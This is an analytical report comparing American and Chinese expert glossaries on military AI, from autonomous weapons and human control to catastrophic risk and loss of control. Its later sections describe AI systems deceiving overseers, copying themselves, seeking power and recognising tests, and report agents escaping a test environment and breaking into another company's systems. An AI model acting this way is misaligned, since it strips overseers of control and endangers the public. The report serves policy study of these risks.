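The table shortens the definitions that Brookings and Tsinghua CISS published for five terms. The last two belong together because the Chinese experts treated them the same way.

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
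|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator could override it | No general definition. "Unacceptable" systems have five characteristics; "acceptable" ones always remain under human control |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough to ensure that the action is lawful; the weapon is tested and the operators are trained | Not an official military term. Humans confirm at critical points, such as target verification and before a strike |
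| Intelligent cluster or swarm | Robots or uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their actions to achieve a goal | First, a set of AI computing units under unified control; then, many simple individuals that complete a task by cooperating |
| Chain of command | The succession of commanding officers through which command is exercised | Nearest term: "command relationship", a line of authority from the top to the basic combat unit |
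| Decision point | A point in space and time when a commander or staff expects to make a key decision | Nearest term: the commander's act of deciding what the troops will do |

**Autonomous weapons.** The American test is about one function. If a weapon can choose a target and attack it without further input, it is autonomous, whether or not anyone can stop it. The Chinese experts quote their government's five characteristics of an "unacceptable" system:

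- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any time during the mission;
- nobody can terminate it once it is active;
- it kills regardless of conditions, place and target;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans predicted.

The wording suggests that a system must have at least these five to be unacceptable.

Suppose a crew launches a munition that circles over a coast for two hours, looks for one type of military radar and dives on the first one it finds. The crew can recall it at any moment. It is still an autonomous weapon system by the American definition, because it chooses the target. It can kill, and it may count as fully autonomous if the crew only watches, but it is not "unacceptable" by the Chinese criteria because the crew can terminate the mission, it attacks only one kind of target, and it does not learn. It probably belongs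 in the "acceptable" class, provided its use complies with the laws of war.

If the enemy jams the radio link and the crew can no longer recall the munition, the American classification stays the same, but the Chinese one becomes uncertain. The experts do not say whether "no means to terminate" describes a weapon's design or its condition at the time. Even if the munition now meets that criterion, it is not unacceptable, because it still isn't indiscriminate and still doesn't learn. But it isn't acceptable either, because it is no longer under human control. Quite ordinary weapons could therefore fit neither Chinese class.

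A government that promised to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons on these terms would give up very little, because it is hard to think of a weapon any military would want that has all five characteristics. The American definition, by contrast, is too broad to distinguish a gun defending a ship against incoming missiles from something far more dangerous. If negotiators agreed to "restrict autonomous weapons" without checking the two lists, the Americans could be thinking of hundreds of existing systems while the Chinese were thinking of none.

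This confusion has already arisen in a separate series of Track II talks, which took up autonomous weapons around 2020. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the talks at about that time. He told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that the two sides were "talking past each other" until both put their definitions in print. Even "system" caused trouble, because the Chinese word might be translated as "platform".

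A smaller difference of this kind concerns missiles. Both lists define an unmanned system in almost the same words, as an electro-mechanical system that carries out missions with no human operator on board, but only the American entry excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. A promise to report every launch of an "unmanned system" could therefore cover a cruise missile under the Chinese definition but not the American one. The Americans admit in a footnote that the Pentagon's dictionary describes a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle.

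**Meaningful human control.** The Chinese experts begin by saying that "meaningful human control" is a concept from scholars' papers, not an official military term. The same is true on the American side, although the American experts mention it only in a footnote. The three components in the table come from a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon's directive instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An American diplomat who hears Chinese officials avoid the phrase "meaningful human control" should not conclude that they reject the idea, since the Pentagon avoids the phrase too.

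The definitions differ most on when the human has to act. The American components describe the quality of a decision but not when it must be made. An officer could meet them by launching the radar-hunting munition if the weapon was well tested and the officer knew enough about the area to be sure the attack was lawful. The Chinese definition requires a person to confirm the target and confirm again before the strike, so the same launch would not meet it.

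The results are reversed when an operator has three seconds to approve each target on a screen and almost no information about any of them. The Chinese definition seems to allow this, because a human confirms every strike, but the operator lacks the information that the American definition requires. Sun Chenghao, who helped write the Chinese definitions, later described a similar weakness in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, to which members of both delegations contributed in 2025. He wrote that the human role in many systems amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight".

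Comparing only the two entries with the same heading exaggerates the disagreement, because a later entry in the Chinese list covers some of the design and testing that the Americans include in meaningful human control. Under "controllability", which the Chinese experts also call "human control", they want human judgement in the research, development, deployment and use of AI, and they want people to be able to suspend or terminate a system's actions.

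Translation adds two further differences. The Chinese text renders "meaningful" as 有目的的 (yǒu mùdì de), which means "purposeful" and loses the suggestion that some human control is only nominal. The Chinese also requires a human to give the *final* confirmation at each critical point, while the English requires only confirmation. A Chinese officer could read this to mean that a person must make the last decision, while an American might think an earlier check was enough.

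**Clusters and swarms.** The American experts give two definitions, both of a group of robots or uncrewed vehicles that coordinate among themselves. One adds that humans direct the overall mission. The Chinese experts follow their national standard in defining an AI cluster as a collection of computing units under unified control, and explain that its nodes may be servers. Their second definition, of "swarm intelligence", is closer to the American meaning, but it calls the members of the swarm "individuals" and does not mention vehicles or weapons.

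The cause is probably the Chinese word 集群 (jíqún), which can refer to a group of servers or a group of drones. The Chinese heading also refers to "cluster intelligence" rather than systems, so a general account of collective behaviour fits it quite well. But the two Chinese definitions describe nearly opposite arrangements, since the computing units are under unified control and the textbook's swarm can solve problems without central control.

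Kahl proposed in 2025 that the two countries notify each other of military exercises with drone swarms. A Chinese official who looked up the term in the Chinese glossary would find definitions of a server cluster and of cooperative problem-solving, but nothing about how many drones make a swarm or how independent they must be. The official would doubtless understand from context that Kahl did not mean servers, but would find it harder to decide whether 20 drones under one pilot's control count as a swarm.

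**Chain of command and decision point.** In the English version, the Chinese experts say that Chinese has no exact equivalent for either term and offer the nearest one. For "chain of command", they give "command relationship" (指挥关系, zhǐhuī guānxì). The American definition describes a succession of officers, while the Chinese one describes a line of authority. The Chinese experts add that commanders may change the relationship and form a new one when operations require it. After an incident, an American might ask who was in the chain of command above a drone unit and expect a list of people. A Chinese counterpart might first need to know which operation was meant, because the unit could have come under a different headquarters for it.

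The mismatch is greater for "decision point". In American planning, this is a moment identified in advance. Staff officers might mark a line on a map and note that the commander will decide whether to launch when an enemy ship crosses it. The nearest Chinese term is 定下决心 (dìngxià juéxīn), roughly "to make up one's mind". It refers to the decision itself, which a commander makes after receiving an order, working out what superiors intend and judging the situation. If an American officer says that a force "has reached a decision point", the commander still has to choose, but a Chinese officer who hears the nearest equivalent may think the commander has already chosen. During a confrontation at sea, this misunderstanding could lead one side to fire first instead of waiting.

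### Trust, records and error rates

Both groups of experts break "trustworthy AI" into smaller qualities, several of which would matter to anyone investigating an accident. They broadly agree that explainability means a system gives people understandable reasons for its output. The American definition of transparency concerns how much information people can get about an AI system and how it was made. The Chinese definition is similar but adds that transparency must not harm national interests. The American entry has no such exception. However, the Pentagon keeps military secrets too, so the Chinese experts may only have been more open about a limit both governments would apply.

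"Traceable" means different things in the two lists. For the American experts, who quote the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, it means that staff understand how a system was developed and how it works, with methods and documents that others can audit. The Chinese experts want a record of the data, processing and outputs at each stage of a system's life, so that people can trace a decision afterwards. Investigators asking why a drone had fired would find the Chinese definition more useful, if the owner let them see the records.

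Neither side puts a number on "reliable". The Americans ask for testing within a system's defined uses, while the Chinese ask for consistent operation, some resistance to attack and a fallback when something goes badly wrong. A number might have started an argument. A former American official told DefenseScoop that in the separate talks Shanahan joined, a Chinese participant once proposed a "75% safety level", possibly as a joke, and the Americans were appalled at the idea of accepting a 25 per cent risk of an accident. Two delegations that agree only that weapons should be "reliable" could easily miss a difference that large.

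### What two texts reveal, and what they leave open

The teams could probably have agreed in good faith on a single sentence about meaningful human control, such as "humans must keep control over the use of force at critical moments". But that sentence would have hidden that the Americans could accept an informed decision at launch, while the Chinese wanted a confirmation before the strike. For "decision point", a translator would have supplied a Chinese phrase for the agreed text, and nobody would have had a reason to ask whether Chinese officers use it.

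China Daily quoted Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese definitions, as saying that the point of the exercise was "understanding why we define things differently". The published lists contain little explanation of the differences. Neither side comments on the other's entries, and apart from the two command terms, the experts rarely warn readers that a heading fits one country badly. The explanations may have come up in the meetings, but readers who have only the documents must infer them from footnotes, some of which are missing from the English version.

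The lists also provide no way to choose between two definitions. If an American message mentions an "autonomous weapon", a Chinese reader can look up what American experts think the term means. That helps if the sender follows the American glossary, but no government has told its officers to do so, and some may never have seen it. Looking up the other side's meaning is not enough for a joint rule, because both countries have to put the same event in the same category.

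By October 2024, the two teams had moved on to the concept of catastrophic risk (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), but they had not finished with military terms. In his 2025 contribution to Sisson's collection, Kahl still wanted the two countries to draw up a common classification of AI failures and incidents. He also asked for "mutual definitions" of dangerous military actions, which would settle, among other things, when destroying another country's system counts as intentional and when it counts as accidental or unauthorised.

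## Nine terms for catastrophe and escalation, March 2025

The glossaries of August 2024 covered drones, swarms and command relationships but had no entry for a disaster. The two teams turned to that subject at their twelfth round, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025. Nearly 40 people took part, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), and Fu Ying and Cecilia Rouse, the president of Brookings, gave speeches.

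Xiao Qian and Tucker Hamilton, a former chief of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, chaired the session on terms. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic then chaired a discussion of how to sort AI risks into levels, and Tom Stefanick of Brookings ran a scenario exercise on AI in command and decision-making systems.

The experts exchanged 20 proposed terms, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), and each side then wrote its own definitions of nine. Brookings added the American definitions to its glossary on 15 March, and CISS announced the Chinese ones a week later. The comparison here covers only the American definitions, except on controllability, which the Chinese experts had already defined in 2024.

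### From weapons to risks

The nine terms are catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, strategic stability, dual-use technology and "out of control AI-powered military crisis".

According to CISS, the session on terms was meant to refine how the two sides classify risks. That fits the rest of the programme, since sorting risks into levels requires names for the levels. Politics may also have helped. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. In the month of the Munich meeting, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Speaking in Paris, Fu Ying linked the new body both to problems with current applications and to "future AI risks", according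 to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. In Washington, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) had called the debate about how to define and rank severe AI hazards "often confusing", and thought that public discussion often overlooked catastrophic risks with serious consequences for national security.

The list still reflects the dialogue's military origins, as four of the nine terms concern armed confrontation between states. "Dual-use technology", a term from export controls, covers goods with both civil and military uses. The entry's examples include software, so the term probably covers almost every AI model.

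### A fifth of the population

Brookings defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a country's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even if only temporarily. The definition of existential risk applies the same percentages to the whole world, and neither definition mentions AI.

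| Area | Population (rounded) | 20 per cent of population | American term for the risk of an event on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | 68 million | Catastrophic |
| China | 1.4 billion | 280 million | Catastrophic |
| World | 8.2 billion | 1.64 billion | Existential |

These thresholds are extremely high. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly 14 per cent of its population. Those deaths alone would not have made the war a catastrophe by this definition, though adding the permanently injured might have. In their London statement of 2026, the IDAIS scientists warned of a threat to "millions of lives", but an AI-assisted attack that killed a few million people in the United States would still fall far below the population threshold.

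Because the threshold is a percentage, the number of people who must be harmed also depends on the country's population. An event that permanently harmed 80,000 people in Iceland would count as catastrophic, while one that killed 60 million Americans would not, unless it also disabled half of the country's infrastructure.

The infrastructure test is much easier to meet because the damage can be temporary and nobody has to be hurt. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity for several hours, trains stopped and phone networks failed. A literal reading of the definition might make this blackout a catastrophe for both countries, which the experts can hardly have intended. A minimum duration would solve the problem. The experts would also need to decide what to count, since half of a country's power stations may supply much more or much less than half of its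 homes.

### Where the percentages come from

A footnote to both definitions cites page 175 of *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith about American defence planning from 1961 to 1969. Enthoven ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office under Defence Secretary Robert McNamara. By the late 1960s, McNamara judged that the United States could deter a Soviet nuclear attack if it could destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in response. Planners called this "assured destruction". The American experts do not explain why they borrowed from the book, but 20 per cent is the low end of McNamara's range for population and 50 per cent is his figure for industry.

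McNamara needed the numbers to decide how many weapons to buy. Beyond a certain point, extra warheads would have added little damage because the largest cities were already targets. This gave planners a reason to stop at that point, but it did not measure how much damage a society can survive. The method gives no reason to think that a country could recover from losing 19 per cent of its people but not 21 per cent.

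The American experts also changed what the percentages measure. McNamara wanted to be able to destroy both people and industry, but under the glossary's definition either kind of damage is enough. "Permanently harm" is also broader than "kill", and infrastructure or livable environment covers much more than factories. Still, strategists in both countries could recognise the old numbers and understand "catastrophic" as roughly the scale of a large nuclear attack.

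### How far this is from extinction

Researchers who study existential risk usually mean something much worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for example by causing human extinction. By the American glossary's definition, 1.64 billion deaths would be enough, but about 6.6 billion people would survive, roughly as many as were alive in 2005. In the usual sense, the event would be existential only if the survivors could never recover.

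The infrastructure test takes the term even further from its usual meaning. A cyberattack that disabled half of the world's infrastructure for only a weekend could meet the definition. But an event that killed everyone in China and nobody elsewhere would not meet the population threshold, because China has about 17 per cent of the world's people. If it also killed everyone in the United States, the total would be 21 per cent, just over the threshold.

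The definition may be too narrow in another way. Suppose a small group used AI to take permanent control of every government without physically harming many people. Humanity would lose the power to choose its future, which many researchers would consider an existential catastrophe. The glossary covers this case only if a loss of freedom counts as permanent harm.

American participants could therefore misunderstand one another even before anything is translated. A scientist who calls a danger "existential" may mean human extinction, while a colleague who follows the glossary may mean a war or a worldwide power failure.

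Chinese participants may also take the word as a political claim. Dong Ting of the Chinese team argued in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the greatest risk of AI?", 2025) that uncertainty about AI has made risk assessment a strategic contest. In her view, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and presents American technology companies as sources of danger and as essential partners in controlling it. She contrasts AI with climate change, which has measurable indicators. The American thresholds quantify only the damage, so two governments could accept both percentages and still disagree about which AI systems might cause that much harm.

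### Escalation and stability

For the two entries on escalation, the American experts adapted *A Vocabulary of Escalation*, a 2024 primer from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of military activity that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant, or that provokes a response that crosses one. Escalation is intentional if a state meant it to happen, and unintentional if the state did not mean to cross the threshold or did not foresee that its actions would do so.

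Only one participant has to consider the threshold significant, so a country can escalate by crossing a threshold it doesn't know about. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat enters waters that another navy treats as closed. The escalation is intentional if a commander sent the boat there as a provocation. It is unintentional if the boat's navigation software failed, or if the commander chose the route without knowing that the waters mattered to the other navy.

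Engineers can repair faulty software, but when a commander doesn't know where the other navy's lines are, the two navies need to tell each other. Using a single word for both cases obscures this difference. The other navy also can't tell the provocation from the software failure or the honest mistake on its radar. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS raises a similar worry about cyber incidents involving AI, which "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation" given the deep distrust between the major powers.

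The American experts define strategic stability as an "impermanent condition" in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. The definition covers conventional and nuclear force, but not arms races.

Some Chinese scholars use the term more broadly. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (roughly, "The impact of AI in American armaments on China–US strategic stability"), Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. They argue that American military AI could prompt a pre-emptive nuclear strike during a crisis. They also expect it to set off a race for AI-enabled weapons, make the technology harder to control and leave each side knowing less about the other's forces.

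If two countries were building AI weapons as fast as they could but saw no advantage in attacking each other, their relationship would be stable by the American definition and unstable in Ding and Jiang's sense. American nuclear strategists also often distinguish crisis stability from arms-race stability, so the American team may have chosen the narrower definition for reasons that have less to do with a national difference. Ding and Jiang are not members of the CISS group and do not speak for it.

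### A crisis that governments can no longer read

The longest of the nine American definitions is for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which can arise in two ways. In one, the design or malfunction of an AI-powered military asset starts a "technological chain reaction" that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. This would probably cover two automated air-defence systems that kept reacting to each other faster than officers could intervene.

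The other route starts when a government uses an AI-powered military asset, whether intentionally, accidentally or without authorisation. This use must create, or occur during, a situation in which governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate it, or whether another country's escalatory actions are intentional. The governments have then lost control of the confrontation, even though the AI may be working exactly as designed.

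This part of the definition depends on what governments know rather than how much damage has occurred. This is because states keep a confrontation limited by choosing actions they expect the other side to interpret correctly, and by fitting their responses to what they think the other side intended. If a drone sinks a patrol boat and the victim's government knows somebody ordered the attack, it can retaliate in proportion. If it knows the software failed, it can demand compensation. If it doesn't know which happened, it has to choose between ignoring what may be a real attack and risking a war over a malfunction.

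AI can make the uncertainty worse because the drone's owners may not know for hours why it fired. They could truthfully deny ordering the attack, but they would probably also deny it if they had ordered it. The other government would need further evidence, such as the drone's records or a visible withdrawal of similar drones, before it could safely believe them.

The definition is sensible about the danger but difficult to apply. Outsiders can rarely observe how confident a government is, and leaders in a confrontation have good reasons to hide their doubts. It is also unclear whether both governments must be uncertain or only one. If leaders on both sides were wrongly certain that an accident was a deliberate attack, the definition would not cover the situation, even though it might be more dangerous than uncertainty on one or both sides.

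The definition also does not fully cover private groups. If terrorists captured an armed drone and used it against a warship, the incident would involve neither a technical failure nor use by a government, so it would not by itself meet either part of the definition. The teams later discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors in Munich in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a report on that misuse and its effects on international security.

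### Controllability and governability

The American experts divide control over an AI system between two terms, controllability and governability. They define controllability, without citing a source, as the ability "to understand, regulate, and manage" the system's decision-making and output. For governability, they quote one of the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Governability means designing AI to do what its makers intended, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. The wording leaves it unclear whether people or the AI must detect those consequences.

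The Chinese experts had already put most of this under a single heading, controllability, in Tsinghua CISS's August 2024 list. They also required that humans bear final responsibility, which neither American entry includes.

| Element | American controllability | American governability | Chinese controllability (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the system decides | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; separate entries on explainability and predictability |
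| Directing or managing the system | Yes | Only through its design | Yes |
| Noticing unintended effects | Not mentioned | Yes | Implied by "supervise" and "evaluate" |
| Stopping the system | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Final human responsibility | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

Much of the Chinese term is therefore closest in meaning to "governability", although the obvious translation is "controllability". Another difference is that the Americans describe an ability that people have or lack, while the Chinese experts describe what people *should* do at each stage from research to use. An engineer could test whether an operator can stop a system, but would need to inspect a company's procedures to see whether it had met the Chinese requirement.

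This difference could matter for large neural networks, many of which developers can supervise and shut down without being able to explain fully how they reach their decisions. If an American and a Chinese official discussed such a system during an incident, the American might say it was not controllable because nobody understood its decisions, while the Chinese official might say it was controllable because an operator could still switch it off. The Americans added a definition of "loss of control" when they returned to this part of their glossary in January 2026.

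## Loss of control defined twice, January 2026

On 20 January 2026, Brookings and Tsinghua CISS each published a definition of "loss of control". Brookings added a one-sentence definition to its glossary, without a footnote. The CISS definition appeared in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, a seven-page bilingual paper by Li Qiang, the military lawyer in the Chinese working group. Li also explains where the definition comes from, recommends safety measures and adds two tests from international law.

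The American experts at Brookings define loss of control as "a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". They say possible causes include misalignment, in which the system behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend, and the system's capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication. Tsinghua CISS considers an AI system out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if humans cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene.

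The two definitions could differ because the English and Chinese terms do not quite match, because institutions in the two countries classify the same problem differently, or because the experts fear different events. A better translation would help only with the first of these.

### What the American sentence covers

The American experts set no minimum for how long a loss of control must last or how much harm it must do. If a survey drone loses its radio link over the sea, flies home by itself and lands safely 20 minutes later, nobody can direct or oversee it for those 20 minutes, so on a literal reading its owners have lost control. The list of causes does not exclude this case, because the word "including" means the listed causes are only examples.

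"Unable to direct or oversee" is also ambiguous. In ordinary English it means that people can do neither, as in "unable to read or write". On that reading, engineers who could follow every step a system took in its logs but could not stop it would still be in control, because they could oversee it. The American experts can hardly have meant that. They may have assumed that overseeing a system includes being able to correct it. Under the Chinese definition, people need both "effective oversight and intervention", so the engineers would have lost control.

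The word "effective" could also matter. An employee who approves several hundred AI decisions an hour is overseeing the system in some sense. That might satisfy the American experts, but the Chinese experts would have good reason to object.

The American list of causes resembles one in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes. Both lists include misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication. But the European drafters were more specific about what people lose, which is the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The American experts had put switching a system off under "governability" in 2025 and did not repeat it in their January 2026 definition.

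### When a malfunction counts

If a translation program leaves the word "not" out of a contract, and the lawyer using it notices and corrects the sentence, there has been no loss of control under the American definition. Under the Chinese definition, the program may have been out of control, because it did not do what people intended. The Chinese experts joined their two conditions with "or", so the lawyer's ability to correct the error makes no difference.

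This part of the definition follows from the ordinary meaning of 失控 (shīkòng). In Chinese, the subject of the verb is usually the thing that goes out of control, such as a car or a fire. The English phrase "loss of control" normally implies a person who lost it. Li finds two dimensions in the general meaning of the Chinese word: a thing no longer follows established rules or human wishes, or people can no longer operate and manage it. He applies both to AI. "Going out of control" would be a closer English heading, and fewer English-speaking readers would be surprised to find malfunctions under it. The gap is therefore mainly one of language.

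The Chinese wording is also a little narrower than its English translation. Li writes that the system 不能 (bùnéng), "cannot", operate as intended, which suggests a lasting inability, while "fails to operate" can describe a single mistake. He adds an example from a 2025 white paper on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, in which an agent departs from its planned behaviour, with "unpredictable physical consequences". The Chinese experts were probably thinking of something worse than a bad translation, but their definition does not specify how serious a failure must be. One of the causes in the example, a failure of resource management, could be an ordinary engineering fault.

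Some English-speaking specialists use the term just as broadly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". It also describes a chatbot bypassing one of its own safeguards as "technically a loss of control event", and treats loss of control as a matter of degree. A diagram in Li's paper similarly shows a scale from loss of control to absolute control, but neither glossary has words for the points in between.

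### The narrower international definition

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, uses a much stricter definition. It requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". The previous year's edition required only "no clear path to regaining control".

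| | American experts | Chinese experts | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has gone wrong | Humans cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not do what humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene | The system operates outside anyone's control |
| Systems covered | Any AI system | Any AI system | General-purpose AI systems |
| Difficulty of regaining control | Not specified | Not specified | Extremely high, or impossible to overcome |
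| A fault that the user can correct at once | Not covered | Can be covered | Not covered |
| Help for terrorists who want weapons knowledge | Not mentioned | Listed as a form of loss of control | Not covered |

The report, published in February 2026, distinguishes loss of control from cases in which today's systems merely behave in unintended ways. Several months later, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, rather than the "passive" kind, in which people depend so heavily on AI for decisions that their own control weakens. Both glossaries could cover a passive case. For example, a ministry might hand so much work to an AI system that none of its remaining staff could check the results. Humans would then be unable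 to oversee the system, even if it did exactly what the ministry wanted.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defends the narrow definition because it reserves the term for catastrophic and existential risks, which need different treatment from lesser failures. The definition is sensible for planning a response to the worst cases but less helpful in the first hours of an incident, when nobody may know yet how difficult it will be to regain control.

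The international definition also shows that nationality alone does not explain the gap between the two glossaries. In the IDAIS statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and other scientists described AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and pose catastrophic and existential risks. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes that definition and several others, but finds them too varied to yield one clear definition, even though they aimed to describe similar concepts.

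This complicates Li's statement that Chinese literature contains no definition of the term for AI. IDAIS publishes its statements in Chinese as well as English, and Li completed his paper five months after the Shanghai meeting. He may have been looking for a definition in Chinese official or academic writing. Without one, he defined control first and treated anything short of it as a loss of control. He drew on a Chinese dictionary and a 2024 work on command and control technology, in which control means being able to assess something accurately and adjust the process. This order has some merit, since *Reframing AI loss of control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises work on the subject for often leaving "control" itself undefined. The Americans do not define it in their entry either, although they define controllability and governability separately.

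### A machine that becomes aware of itself

Li's main source is China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. It came from a standards committee and a national cybersecurity centre, both under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. Experts from research institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it. Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is not binding, though they expect it to influence technical standards and perhaps regulation.

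The passage Li quotes describes a sudden, unexpected leap in an AI system's intelligence. The system obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, develops self-awareness and seeks power, creating a risk that it will compete with humans for control. Most of this scenario appeared in the framework's first version in 2024. According to NDTV's *Explained*, which carried a Reuters report, the drafters added the sudden leap in 2025.

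An American safety researcher would recognise most of this. The copying matches "self-replication" in the Brookings entry, and the leap in intelligence is close to "self-improvement", although the Chinese drafters do not specify what would cause it. The obvious difference is self-awareness, because English-language researchers usually try to avoid questions about what a machine experiences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines dangerous capabilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects. It uses "situational awareness" for a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, for example to recognise that someone is testing it. Evaluators can look for this ability, but they have no accepted test for self-awareness.

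Officials who took the Chinese scenario literally might dismiss an agent that had copied itself onto other computers if nobody believed it was self-aware. Li's own definition avoids this problem because it does not mention self-awareness, so a system could meet either of its conditions without being self-aware. He presents the framework's passage only as a useful reference.

The Chinese entry never mentions deception, which the Americans name as a cause. This matters because people may think their oversight is effective when the system is misleading them. But the omission is weak evidence that Chinese experts do not fear deception, since deception was the main subject of the Shanghai statement. Li worked mostly from a government framework, which may explain the difference better than his view of the threat does.

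Differences in priority are easier to find. In a November 2025 safety report, the state-linked think tank CAICT gave both self-awareness and loss of control "medium-low priority", according to AI Safety in China, because they would be very severe but were unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring. In September 2026, Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised". Tse's organisation promotes international cooperation on AI safety, so he has reason to emphasise agreement, but the overlap between the scenarios supports his claim.

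The framework has since changed. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that version 3.0, released in September 2026, warns that AI has shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control. This warning is closer to the American worry about self-improvement than the idea of a sudden awakening is.

### Weapons knowledge under the same heading

Li also lists "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", again following the framework. AI developers train models on large collections of text that include basic weapons science. Terrorists could use a model, together with its ability to search outside documents, to learn how to design, make and use such weapons. Existing controls would then stop working.

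English-language writers would normally call this misuse. Sheehan and Singer do so when they discuss the same passage of the framework, and they treat loss of human control over advanced AI as a separate subject. The person asking for the weapon design is acting deliberately, and the model may be doing exactly what that person asks, but control over the knowledge has been lost.

The Chinese word makes it easier to group the two problems, because knowledge can also be described as 失控 when it spreads beyond the authorities' reach. But language does not fully explain the choice. Elsewhere in the same entry, Li recommends stricter management of how people use AI to prevent 滥用 (lànyòng), the usual word for misuse, so he had the distinction available and still placed both problems under one heading. The gap is therefore partly doctrinal, since the Chinese experts group risks by the failure of a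 control system, whether it governs a machine or dangerous information. The two countries' threat models differ little. Siddiqui and colleagues compared domestic documents and found quite strong overlap between the two countries' concerns about AI and these weapons.

The example also fits poorly with the definition above it. If a model answers a terrorist's question about nerve agents when its developer intended it to refuse, it has departed from the developer's objectives but not the terrorist's. The phrase "human-intended objectives" does not specify whose intentions count. The Americans have a related problem with the word "humans". If thieves steal a model and run it on their own computers, its developer can no longer direct it, but the thieves can. Under the international definition, this is clearly not a loss of control, because someone still controls the model.

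Misuse can also lead to loss of control in the narrow sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the possibility that somebody could deliberately instruct an AI system to resist every attempt to stop it. Humans might then be unable to end an incident that a person started on purpose. Sorting every case into either "misuse" or "loss of control" would therefore fail too, although it would be clearer than using one term for both.

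### What the English version changes

Li's paper follows each part of the Chinese text with an English version. The two versions differ in several places, and the most serious error is in the passage on weapons.

| Subject | Chinese, translated literally | English version | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing definitions | None exists yet (尚不存在) | "No established definition" | The English claims less |
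| The leap in intelligence | One cannot rule it out (不排除) | AI "may undergo" it | The English sounds slightly more like a forecast |
| Self-awareness | The awakening (觉醒) of "self-awareness", in quotation marks | "Emergence of AI self-awareness" | The quotation marks, which suggest some distance, disappear |
| Control of weapons knowledge | If people cannot manage it effectively (如不能有效管控) | "Without insufficient management" | The condition means the opposite |
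| Terrorists | They will exploit it (将被…利用) | They "may be able to" acquire knowledge | A prediction becomes a possibility |
| Risks to human survival | Loss-of-control risks (失控风险) | "Uncontrolled risks" | The term under definition disappears |
| Emergency response | Incidents of AI going out of control (人工智能失控事件) | "Incidents where AI loses control" | The AI, and not its operators, seems to lose control |
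| Testing | Developers test regularly (开发者定期进行测试) | Developers "will be required" to test | A recommended practice becomes a duty |

The phrase "without insufficient management" literally means that terrorists may gain weapons knowledge if management is good enough. Most readers will notice the mistake, because the next sentence describes existing controls as ineffective. The mistake is easier to miss in a short quotation or a machine-generated summary. Other words in the sentence match the framework's English wording as Sheehan and Singer quote it, so the mistake may have come from the official translation or from CISS.

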